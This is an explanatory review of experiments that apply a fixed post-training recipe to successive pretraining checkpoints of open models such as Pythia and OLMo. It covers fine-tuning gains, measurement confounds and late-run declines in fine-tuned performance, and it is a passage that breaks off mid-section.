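# Applying one post-training recipe to successive checkpoints of a single pretraining run

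## Checkpoints, recipes and what the comparison measures

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a text. A modern run covers trillions of tokens. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Most companies publish only the last checkpoint or none at all, but a few groups publish the whole series. Researchers can then give several checkpoints from one run the same further training and see how the outcome depends on the amount of pretraining.

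That further training is called post-training. A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts paired with desired answers. Preference optimisation uses prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the pairs, without first training a separate model to predict which answer people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grader is a program that checks something like the final number in a maths problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable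 rewards (RLVR).

Developers usually chain these methods. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, applied SFT and then DPO to the Allen Institute for AI's first open model. For its successor, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, added RLVR at the end. The institute also publishes the intermediate models from these stages; *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the sequence for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. From here on, "checkpoint" means a state of the model from pretraining, not from these post-training stages. "Recipe" means a fixed post-training procedure, consisting of the data, the algorithm, the number of steps and the rule for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which is the optimiser's step size).

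Researchers also use the same checkpoints for another experiment that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) load a checkpoint and its optimiser state, edit the text that the model originally saw next, and rerun that stretch of pretraining. They change the data that follow a fixed checkpoint, whereas the checkpoint comparison applies the same data to different checkpoints.

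### The open runs

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a suite of models for studying training over time. It has eight model sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. Counting the untrained start, 144 of these are evenly spaced, about 2 billion tokens apart, and the other ten fall within the first 512 steps. For Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, the LLM360 project shuffled the whole dataset once and cut it into 360 equal chunks (*LLM360*, 2023). The project saved a checkpoint after each chunk, according to *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), which gives the total as 1.3 trillion tokens. OLMo has hundreds of released checkpoints for its first generation and thousands for its second, and *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of every intermediate checkpoint for the third.

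| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate and data stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | 4,300 (70M) to 25 (12B) | Cosine decay to 10% of the peak; one data mix |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 1.3T | 190 | One shuffled mix in 360 chunks |
| OLMo 1 | 1B; 7B | 2T, with later checkpoints to 3T; 2.46T | 2,000 to 3,000; 350 | Linear decay to 10% of the peak; reshuffled second pass over the data |
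| OLMo 2 | 7B; 13B; 32B | 4.05T; 5.6T; 6.6T | 580; 430; 210 | Cosine decay, then mid-training on new data with linear decay to zero |
| Olmo 3 | 7B; 32B | up to 5.9T in pretraining | up to 840; up to 180 | Pretraining, 100B tokens of mid-training, then 50B (7B) or 100B (32B) of long-context training |

The fourth column matters because the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model pretrained far beyond it counts as overtrained. The largest Pythia model is barely above that ratio, so a null result on it would be little evidence about overtraining. OLMo-1B is at least 100 times above it, which makes it an extreme case, and it is also a small model.

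Two newer families belong on the list: SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and the Swiss Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The latest Apertus training, reported in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), continues pretraining at a constant learning rate for two stages and lowers the rate to a tenth of its peak only in the third. This schedule suits checkpoint work unusually well because checkpoints from the first two stages differ in training tokens but not in learning rate.

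Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, compiled a longer list that also includes OpenLLaMA, TinyLlama, Baichuan 2, BLOOM and RedPajama-INCITE, and explained why they rejected most of it. They wanted models that were mainly English, had a single pretraining stage and were trained on more than a trillion tokens. They also tried RedPajama-INCITE, found that fine-tuning improved it only slightly, and settled on OLMo-1B. This was sensible for a study that used about 1,100 GPU-hours, but it means they chose the model partly for how well it responded to fine-tuning. OLMo-1B appears often in this literature, and results from it may slightly overstate how well the recipes work.

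### Base score, post-trained score and gain

Let t be the number of tokens a checkpoint has seen. Its base score S(t) is its result on some test before the recipe, and its post-trained score F(t) is the result afterwards. The gain is the difference:

G(t) = F(t) − S(t)

Between two checkpoints, the change in F is the change in S plus the change in G. If S rises from 50 to 52 while G falls from 6 to 3, F falls from 56 to 55. The base model scores higher at the later checkpoint and the recipe helps at both, but the finished model is slightly worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind in OLMo-1B, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

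Each test has its own S, F and G. G is normally positive on the target-task score, which measures what the recipe trains for. It is often negative on general scores, which measure abilities the recipe does not train, and its size is then the amount of forgetting. Papers often label the two kinds of score in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD).

G is the most tempting of the three quantities to plot and the easiest to misread, because it inherits every oddity of the base score. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, publish before-and-after accuracies for MultiBERT, a set of older, smaller language models with public checkpoints. One of their tests, MRPC, asks whether two sentences are paraphrases:

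| Pretraining steps | S | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning almost certainly did not lose most of its effect late in pretraining, despite the figures in the last column. The base scores of 0.32 and 0.69 add up to about 1, as one would expect if the untuned model gave every sentence pair the same answer and only switched that answer between checkpoints. F rises steadily throughout, and it is the more reliable measure when S is near or below chance.

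### What stays fixed and what moves with t

Two checkpoints of one run share their architecture, random initial weights and data order, and the later one is the earlier one plus more training. Two separately released models differ in all of these respects, so comparing them can hardly isolate the effect of more pretraining.

The learning rate changes along with the token count. In OLMo 1, it falls linearly to a tenth of its peak, so the rate halfway through is about 55% of the peak, or five and a half times the final rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that in their own tests on public checkpoints, every token budget had a different final learning rate. The difference matters, since Groeneveld and colleagues improved the finished OLMo-7B by lowering the rate to zero over just 1,000 extra steps, which added about 4 billion tokens to the original 2.46 trillion.

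One remedy is to run a separate cooldown for each token budget. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) provide an example in *Train Once, Answer All*, though they had another purpose. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from scratch on its original schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over 10,000 more, which produced a finished model at 210 billion tokens. Springer and colleagues did the equivalent with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, annealing each one to zero at budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens. This approach requires extra pretraining, which public checkpoints were supposed to make unnecessary.

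The data may change as well. OLMo 2 ends with mid-training, a late stage on selected, higher-quality text that takes 5 to 10% of the training compute. The mix that Walsh and colleagues describe includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and the training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Anyone who fine-tunes OLMo 2 checkpoints on GSM8K is therefore repeating data that some of the checkpoints were already trained on. The final 7B base model is the average of three separate mid-training runs with different data orders, and the 13B and 32B models are averages of four, so none of them is a checkpoint from the original run.

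*How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing step-by-step procedures, shows how much a data stage can affect S. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose only from 1.51 to 1.59 over the last 40% of its pretraining steps. It scored 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after the full post-training, so post-training lowered its score by 0.43 points. If the comparison starts from the end of pretraining instead, the post-trained model appears to have gained 4.37 points, but all of that gain came from mid-training. A plot with tokens on the horizontal axis would hide the source of the gain unless its author marked where the data changed.

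A single run cannot show how much the results depend on chance in pretraining. With a different random initialisation or data order, the curve might have bent at a different point. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine additional Pythia pretraining runs with different random seeds, which offer a partial check.

### Choices that alter the answer

The fine-tuning learning rate is probably the most important choice. A researcher can use one rate for all checkpoints or tune it for each. Using one rate shows how differently the checkpoints respond to the same treatment. But a rate that suits the middle of the run may be too large for the end, and then the late checkpoint looks bad because of a problem any practitioner would have fixed. Tuning the rate for each checkpoint is closer to practice and shows how good a model one could get from each one.

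Springer and colleagues used both policies. For the public checkpoints they picked, at each one, the rate with the best target-task score; for part of their work on tiny models they held the rate fixed. They also set out what tuning can and cannot rescue, supposing that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage:

- If the best rate stays the same as pretraining goes on, both target-task and general scores eventually get worse.
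- If it falls slowly, the target-task score may keep improving while the general score declines.
- If it falls quickly, both can improve, because the smaller steps make up for the greater fragility.

The best learning rate depends on the criterion used to choose it. If the only criterion is the target-task score, a small improvement on that task outweighs any amount of forgetting. A lab that cared about general ability would choose a lower rate and might get a different curve from the same checkpoints. A tuned result therefore means little unless the tuning criterion is known.

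A similar problem arises with the length of fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze gave every OLMo-1B checkpoint three passes over each task's data, and they point out that checkpoints may converge at different speeds. If an early checkpoint learns slowly, a fixed number of steps ends its training too soon, and its low F reflects slow learning rather than a limit on what it can reach. Training every checkpoint to convergence avoids this, but the slow learners then undergo more change to their weights and have more opportunity to forget. Reporting F at several points during fine-tuning would show which effect is at work and take only modest extra compute.

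A base model has not learned to answer in a given format, so researchers usually test it with a few-shot prompt, which places several worked examples before the real question. Sun and Dredze used four examples, after trying zero, two, four and six. They found that early checkpoints depended heavily on a test prompt that matched the format of the fine-tuning data, while later ones worked with a plain instruction. The choice of prompt can therefore change the measured rate of improvement across checkpoints as well as the scores themselves.

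The scoring method matters even more. On the last checkpoint, Sun and Dredze compared letting the model write its answer freely with picking the permitted label to which it assigned the highest probability. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model scored 0.0 by the first method and 0.327 by the second, about what guessing among three labels would give. The fine-tuned model scored 0.786 and 0.792, so the gain was either 0.79 or 0.47. On STS-B, a sentence-similarity test, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.0 to 0.775 by the first method but lowered it from 0.964 to 0.744 by the second. The 0.964 seems more likely to reflect a lopsided set of labels than mastery of the task. On both tests, the choice of method changed the base model's score far more than the fine-tuned model's.

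Finally, studies differ in the number of seeds, meaning repeated fine-tuning runs with different random choices such as the order of examples. Springer and colleagues averaged three. Sun and Dredze estimated uncertainty only by resampling the test results, and they list the missing variation in training as a limitation. If repeated fine-tunes of one checkpoint scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with n independent runs per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints' averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n) points, which is 1.4 for single runs and 0.8 for three. The hypothetical fall from 56 to 55 would reach two standard deviations only with at least eight runs at each checkpoint. Many effects in this field are one to three points in size.

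### How far apart two fine-tunes can land

The Butterfly Effect study gives some reason to doubt that the scatter is the same at every checkpoint. Kwok and colleagues make two copies of a network, change the weights of one slightly, and train both on identical data in the same order. All other randomness is switched off, so any difference at the end must come from that change.

They measure the difference mainly by the loss barrier. Imagine a straight line between the two finished sets of weights, θ and θ′, and compute the training loss ℓ at points along it. The barrier is the greatest height by which the loss rises above a straight interpolation between its two end values:

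$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

If the barrier is zero, the twins are in the same low-loss region, and averaging their weights would do no harm. A high barrier means they are separate solutions, though possibly equally good.

The OLMo-1B experiment started from three checkpoints, at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned each on GSM8K for 5,000 steps at a single peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and averaged the results over two runs. Barriers were higher for later checkpoints, for larger weight changes, and for changes made earlier in fine-tuning. In image classifiers, by contrast, longer pretraining had made fine-tuning more stable. Results for MultiBERT were mixed, with the longest-pretrained checkpoint showing the highest barriers on two of five language tasks, QNLI and RTE.

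On those two MultiBERT tasks, the checkpoint with the highest barriers also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning (0.91 on QNLI, against 0.89 and 0.84 for the earlier ones), so a barrier is no substitute for a score. The OLMo-1B result concerns the distance between solutions, and the experiment did not measure how much GSM8K accuracy varies from seed to seed. It does suggest that results from late checkpoints may vary more, in which case three seeds at 4 billion tokens and three at 3 trillion would not give the same precision. Ordinary fine-tunes, which also differ in the order of their data, should on average diverge at least as far as these closely matched runs. A study that reports one pooled error bar for the whole run assumes that seed-to-seed variation is the same at every checkpoint, which it could have checked.

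### Three senses of alignability

When a recipe is meant to change a model's conduct rather than its skill, such as by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or admit ignorance, the main property of interest in a checkpoint is its alignability. This means how readily the recipe gives the checkpoint the intended behaviour and how well that behaviour lasts. Alignability covers three things that need different experiments.

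The comparison directly measures only responsiveness. Researchers apply the recipe, test the behaviour, and read off F and G as they would for any other score. All the cautions about learning rates, steps and seeds still apply.

A checkpoint may also already hold representations that the recipe can use. Pretraining text contains many honest, cruel, servile and careful characters, and a model that predicts such text well may come to encode those traits before anyone trains it to show them. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the model's internal activations. For example, a persona vector is a direction in those activations that raises or lowers a character trait when added. If researchers can find a working one in a checkpoint, the checkpoint already represents the trait in a form that can be adjusted, whatever S shows. A checkpoint that responds to the recipe did not necessarily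 have the representation beforehand, because a long enough recipe might build it from nothing. A checkpoint that has a usable representation may also fail to respond, because a recipe with too few steps or too low a learning rate may not change it.

To measure retention, the experimenter fine-tunes the model again after the recipe, this time on something unrelated, as customers routinely do, and repeats the behavioural test. If the new score is H(t), the amount lost is F(t) − H(t). Suppose an early checkpoint refuses 90% of dangerous requests after the recipe and 85% after the second round, while a late one refuses 95% and then 60%. The late checkpoint is more alignable at release but less alignable after further fine-tuning, so an experiment that stops at F(t) would rank the two wrongly for anyone who intends to let users fine-tune the model.

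## Pretraining gains that appear only after fine-tuning

A model's score on a test can stay at chance throughout a pretraining run, even as later checkpoints score steadily higher after fine-tuning on the same task. Sun and Dredze's *Amuro & Char* was the early study that showed this across one run's checkpoints, and later work on larger models has found a similar pattern.

### What fine-tuning brought out in OLMo-1B

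Sun and Dredze took checkpoints of OLMo-1B at even intervals of training tokens, plus the first and last. They fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: summarising news articles (XSum), writing a question to fit an answer (SocialIQa), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and spotting paraphrases (Paws). Each task had 6,000 training examples, and training was short, with three passes in batches of eight (2,250 steps). They also fine-tuned each checkpoint for five passes on TÜLU, a general mixture of instruction data, and tested those models on standard question-answering benchmarks. They used 18 datasets in total.

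On tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a passage, the untuned model improved quickly at first and levelled off by about step 342,000, and fine-tuning added almost nothing. On MNLI, XSum and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), the untuned model never improved, however many examples the prompt contained, but fine-tuning helped a great deal. On MNLI, later checkpoints also scored higher than earlier ones after fine-tuning, even though their base scores were no higher.

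The paper is unclear about how this benefit changes over the run. It states that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones, but in the next sentence it states that the benefit grows until about step 424,000. The average gains in the paper's appendix resolve this inconsistency. The token column below uses the step counts that Springer and colleagues list for the same run, where step 358,000 corresponds to 1.5 trillion tokens.

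| Step | Tokens | Mean gain where the base model improves in pretraining | Mean gain where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4B | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 18,000 | 75B | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| 342,000 | 1.43T | 0.004 | 0.286 |
| 424,000 | 1.78T | 0.010 | 0.297 |
| 505,000 | 2.12T | 0.030 | 0.304 |
| 592,000 | 2.48T | 0.027 | 0.297 |
| 738,000 | 3.09T | 0.021 | 0.264 |
| Final release | about 3.1T | −0.005 | 0.290 |

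On tests like MNLI, fine-tuning improves the checkpoint at step 342,000 more than four times as much as the one at step 1,000. Earlier checkpoints gain more only on tests like HellaSwag, where the early gain is just 0.048.

I would not put much weight on the exact turning points, though.

The run ends near step 740,000, so the last two rows come from almost the same weights, yet their gains differ by 0.026, more than the spread in gains between steps 342,000 and 592,000. The table has no checkpoint between 75 billion and 1.43 trillion tokens, which is more than two-fifths of the run, and the gain could have levelled off anywhere in that gap. The safe reading is that the gain grew a lot over the first 1.4 trillion tokens and little, if at all, over the remaining 1.7 trillion.

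Leaked test data does not explain why the base model improved on some datasets and not others. Sun and Dredze report that the datasets on which it improved are absent from OLMo's pretraining data, while it never improved on MNLI and XSum, which are more likely to have leaked. Fine-tuning failed to help on HellaSwag even at early checkpoints that did badly on it, so a lack of room for gains does not fully explain where fine-tuning fails to help.

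Different fine-tuning recipes may explain part of the difference between the HellaSwag and MNLI results. The HellaSwag scores come from models tuned on the general TÜLU mixture, whereas the MNLI scores come from models tuned on 6,000 examples of MNLI itself. The two recipes are unlikely to help equally. BoolQ is an exception, since it improved after tuning on the general mixture even though its base score was flat.

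Sun and Dredze concluded that stopping pretraining early need not harm the fine-tuned model, and that a developer on a tight budget might do better to fine-tune sooner. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining of the same model even made some fine-tuned versions worse. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tries reinforcement learning on a model's early checkpoints. But the advice to stop early depends on the fine-tuned score levelling off at about the same point as the base score, which roughly happened in OLMo-1B but not in a larger, more recent run.

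### The same pattern at 30 billion parameters

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The team wanted to know during the run whether further training was worthwhile, so it gave a series of checkpoints the same short supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 6.3 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction data.

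Between 4.1 and 7 trillion pretraining tokens, the average base score fell from 60.96 to 60.76, while the post-trained score rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score stayed within a range of less than one point, moving from 64.59 to 65.21, while the post-trained score rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A team that relied only on the base scores might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was working.

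The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so a half-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints means little. The overall trend is stronger evidence, since the post-trained score rose in 10 of the 12 steps between successive tested checkpoints across the two intervals. The learning rate was constant throughout, and each interval falls within a single stage of the data plan, which removes two common confounds.

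The main weakness is that the base average covers 22 benchmarks and the post-trained average covers a different set of 13. Some of the apparent hidden progress could be ordinary progress in maths or code that the base suite measures poorly. Sun and Dredze's MNLI result is less open to this problem because it uses the same test before and after tuning.

SFT also changed the order of the checkpoints. Among 13 checkpoints from the first stage, the one at 7 trillion tokens ranked sixth by base score and first after SFT. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.80 in that group and 0.44 among ten later checkpoints. With only ten checkpoints, the lower figure is compatible with no relationship.

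### Work on Pythia and on chess

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on five datasets, in 750 runs with varying amounts of data. He trained every run to convergence and measured the loss on held-out text. He then fitted this formula, where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the number of fine-tuning examples:

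$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Pretraining can shrink only the term containing p. G, the "transfer gap", is what would remain in the bracket after unlimited pretraining, and E is the loss that no amount of data removes. Under Barnett's fitted values for a synthetic encyclopedia of a fictional world, the bracket is about 4.4 at step 1,000, 2.9 at step 10,000 and 2.6 at the end of the run. Most of the benefit came within the first 21 billion tokens, and more pretraining on the same data could have lowered the bracket by only another 0.05.

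Loss after fine-tuning fell smoothly with more pretraining on four of the datasets. The exception was a house cat genome, where the results were erratic, probably because it has so little in common with Pythia's pretraining text. These results support the idea that checkpoints become continuously better starting points for fine-tuning. They do not show gains that appear only after fine-tuning, because Barnett did not look for tasks on which the untuned model was not improving.

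*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measured learning speed instead. It trained checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, taken at 2, 21 and 210 billion tokens, on a curriculum of progressively harder reasoning problems. With the same compute limit, later checkpoints advanced faster. A copy with random initial weights completed 35 stages with about 12 times that compute, so pretraining was not strictly necessary for learning the early stages, but it greatly reduced the compute required.

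In chess, base and fine-tuned scores seem to move together. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games and fine-tuned them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those that were stronger after pretraining were still stronger after SFT. This may be because solving a puzzle means predicting the next moves in a game, which the models already did in pretraining. If so, base scores would show improvements that an unfamiliar answer format might otherwise hide.

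Comparisons that use checkpoints from the middle of a run can confuse the effect of more text with the effect of a falling learning rate. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models whose full training schedule ended at those budgets, and the checkpoints did consistently worse, including on maths. Early OLMo-1B checkpoints may have the same handicap. If so, some of the rise in their fine-tuned scores comes from the falling learning rate, not the extra text. The 30-billion-parameter run does not have this problem.

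### When plain instructions begin to work

Sun and Dredze tested the fine-tuned models with three prompt wordings and found that early checkpoints need a familiar format, while later ones also work with a plain instruction. One version kept the layout of the training examples, with labelled fields for the input and the answer. Another described the task in ordinary English, such as asking the model to read a text and provide a summary. A third gave only the raw input, so the model had to infer the task from the four worked examples.

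The raw version did worst. The final version of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, did about equally well with the other two. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model to format its answer, and that further pretraining makes it better at following instructions.

This is following instructions only in a rather weak sense, because the prompt still contained four solved examples and the model had just trained on the task. The result shows that later checkpoints still work when the wording changes, which is probably part of instruction-following but falls well short of carrying out an unfamiliar request.

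Repeating the test on newer models would be harder. OLMo-1B had a single pretraining stage, but *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that more and more developers add instruction data during mid-training. If a checkpoint from such a run suddenly handles plain instructions, the cause may be the newly added instruction data.

### What the recipe removed

Fine-tuning could lower scores on tasks outside the recipe. Sun and Dredze measured this by taking the change in score on each dataset a model was not tuned on, dividing it by the base score, and averaging the results. Models tuned on classification lost 61.4% on generation tasks, while models tuned on generation changed by 0.3% on classification, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Llama 3 8B, tuning on classification led to a 61.0% loss on generation, and tuning on generation led to a 10.6% gain on classification.

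The asymmetry is partly an artefact, because the base model was mostly guessing on the classification tests and had little ability to lose there. The loss on generation is easier to believe, since a model trained for 2,250 steps to produce one-word labels is likely to write poor summaries. Sun and Dredze saw this loss at every stage of pretraining.

Fine-tuning on one dataset could raise or lower scores even on closely related ones. Training on MNLI improved scores on other tests of whether one sentence follows from another, while training on PAWS lowered scores on other paraphrase datasets.

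### Forecasting when an ability will appear

If fine-tuning brings out an ability before prompting can, it might help predict what a larger model will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They studied emergent abilities, on which models score at chance until some point in scaling and then start to improve.

They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instead of counting tokens, they placed each checkpoint by its pretraining loss L, and they described the score on a task as a flat line followed by a slope:

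$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

B is the performance floor, A is the steepness of the improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuned models followed the same curve shape as prompted ones but began improving at a higher loss, when the model was weaker. With more fine-tuning data, improvement began at a still higher loss. The three model sizes gave similar results at equal pretraining loss.

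This would explain the MNLI result. Between the bend for fine-tuned models and the bend for prompted ones, the post-trained score rises while the base score stays flat. OLMo-1B may have spent most of its run in that interval and never reached the point where prompting works. The explanation also implies that very early checkpoints should gain little from fine-tuning, and they did.

To make forecasts, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data D and fitted the position of the bend:

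$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They then extrapolated D down to the handful of examples in a prompt. The forecast fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true bend, as measured with the larger models, on all four of their tests. They also held back the stronger checkpoints to test how far ahead they could forecast. On MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, the method worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of maths problems, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

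The method can be fragile. Removing the three smallest data subsets for CommonsenseQA raised the error from 0.003 to 0.988 nats, nearly ten times the tolerance. The method also gives warning only two to four times ahead in compute, and developers often scale up by more than that between generations.

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability that is already there or speeds up its formation. On MMLU, a rank-1 LoRA update, which limits each weight matrix to a very simple change, moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning. Such a small change seems better suited to redirecting an existing ability than to building a new one. But the bend kept moving as they added data, which looks more like learning. Prefix tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains only an extra input to the model, did not move the bend at all.

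### Why a flat base score is weak evidence

A test score combines what a model could use to solve a task with its success in turning that into the required answer. A deliberately crude model makes the point. Let c be the chance score, k(t) the share of questions for which the checkpoint has the necessary information, and r the share of those on which it produces the right label:

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,r\,k(t)$$

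With three labels, c is 0.33, and k might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 during pretraining. If the untuned model rarely maps its information onto the labels, with r at 0.02, the base score rises from 0.337 to 0.343, which is too small a change to notice. If fine-tuning raises r to 0.95, the post-trained score rises from 0.52 to 0.78 over the same period.

Coarse scoring can hide progress too, because accuracy does not change until the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. But coarse scoring cannot be the whole explanation, since Snell and colleagues still saw a flat stretch and a bend on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored the probability of the correct answer.

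Better tests of base models can reveal some of the differences that otherwise appear only after fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) applied the same SFT recipe for coding agents to three base models, which then solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the problems in a standard software-engineering benchmark. Finer tests of the models before fine-tuning, such as how well they predicted the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions, ranked them in the same order. Two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

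In a larger set of models, some base-model measurements predicted performance after fine-tuning much better than others. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and tested whether such measurements could predict which of any two would do better after SFT. Perplexity, the usual measure of next-token prediction, identified the better model in only 33 to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The most predictive few-shot score was right for 70 to 77% of pairs. The variants differed in training objective and data, so the result does not carry over directly to checkpoints of one run, where such differences are smaller.

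A model can also get worse during pretraining while its scores stay flat. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the Apertus models' results on common datasets were stable across pretraining. But on tests with deliberately flipped labels, the same models alternated between following the examples in the prompt and relying on memorised associations. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 generalised better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion.

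Fine-tuning every checkpoint before testing it is the obvious way to reveal these gains, and it also makes scores easier to compare. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that an untuned model may score well merely because it has seen more material resembling the test, and that training all models on the task first reduces this advantage. But the paper also cautions that SFT on different reasoning datasets can give the same base model substantially different scores. If post-trained scores stay flat across checkpoints, that may only mean the recipe used the wrong data.

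## Longer pretraining followed by worse fine-tuned models

A base model can also keep improving while the model fine-tuned from it gets worse. Springer and colleagues found this in the last quarter of the OLMo-1B run, the same run in which Sun and Dredze had found gains that appeared only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's performance fell by only about 2 or 3%, but this followed some 740 billion tokens of extra pretraining, which should have improved it.

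### Three runs and three recipes

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of three public pretraining runs: OLMo-1B (from 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens), OLMo-2-7B (80 billion to 3.9 trillion) and LLM360's Amber (120 billion to 1.3 trillion). They fine-tuned every checkpoint in three ways.

Two of the recipes, Anthropic-HH and TÜLU, teach a model to follow instructions. Anthropic-HH contains 180,000 instructions, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. Developers normally use it for preference optimisation, but Springer and colleagues ran SFT on only the chosen replies. For TÜLU, they used a random 200,000 of the first version's 490,000 examples to save compute. The remaining recipe, LLaVA, turns a language model into one that accepts images. It first trains an adapter between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the whole system on instructions about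 pictures.

The team tried seven learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the instruction datasets, and five between 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LLaVA. At each checkpoint they kept the rate that gave the best target-task score, and they averaged results over three fine-tuning runs.

For instruction tuning, Springer and colleagues measured target-task performance with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here Llama 3 70B Instruct) compares two models' answers to the same instruction. The score is how often the tested model's answer wins against a reference model's. The reference is usually GPT-4, but 1-billion-parameter models beat it so rarely that their scores are all near zero. Springer and colleagues instead used a weaker reference with the same architecture as the tested model, fine-tuned on the same data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. This reference differs for each model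 and dataset, so scores cannot be compared across them. Scores along a single pretraining run are comparable only if the reference stayed the same throughout, which their description implies, although they do not specify which pretraining checkpoint it came from.

For LLaVA, the target-task score was the average of five vision-language benchmarks. The general scores came from standard tests such as ARC (school science questions), PIQA (practical physical knowledge), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HellaSwag. Each prompt in these tests included five worked examples.

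### The late decline in OLMo-1B

The base model improved throughout the run on every test that Springer and colleagues used. The fine-tuned models did not:

| Recipe | Target-task score late in the run | General scores late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Up to 3% lower at 3.1T tokens than at 2.35T | About 2% lower on ARC; PIQA and HellaSwag also fall |
| TÜLU | Falls beyond about 2.5T | Fall beyond about 2.5T |
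| LLaVA | Keeps rising | PIQA falls; on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the tuned model drops further below the base model |

After Anthropic-HH tuning, the checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens was about as good as the one at 1.5 trillion. The second half of pretraining therefore did not help anyone who planned to use this recipe, although it still helped anyone using the base model without tuning.

It is unclear whether these percentages are percentage points or relative changes. At an AlpacaEval score near 50, a fall of 3 points is about twice as large as a relative fall of 3%. The calculations below assume points, the reading more favourable to the finding.

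The LLaVA result shows why a study needs to measure text ability as well as performance on the target task. Longer pretraining kept improving the model's answers to questions about images, so a team that tested only that task would have seen no reason to stop. But the same fine-tuning also removed more of the model's text ability as pretraining went on. PIQA was the only text benchmark where this loss was large enough to make the fine-tuned model worse than one from an earlier checkpoint. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the main finding was a growing gap between base and fine-tuned scores, which can occur even when both scores rise.

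### What counts as catastrophic overtraining

Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases in which pretraining beyond some token budget lowers a model's performance after a later modification. The modification can be fine-tuning, compressing the weights to lower precision, or adding random noise to them. The inflection point is the token budget at which this performance starts to fall.

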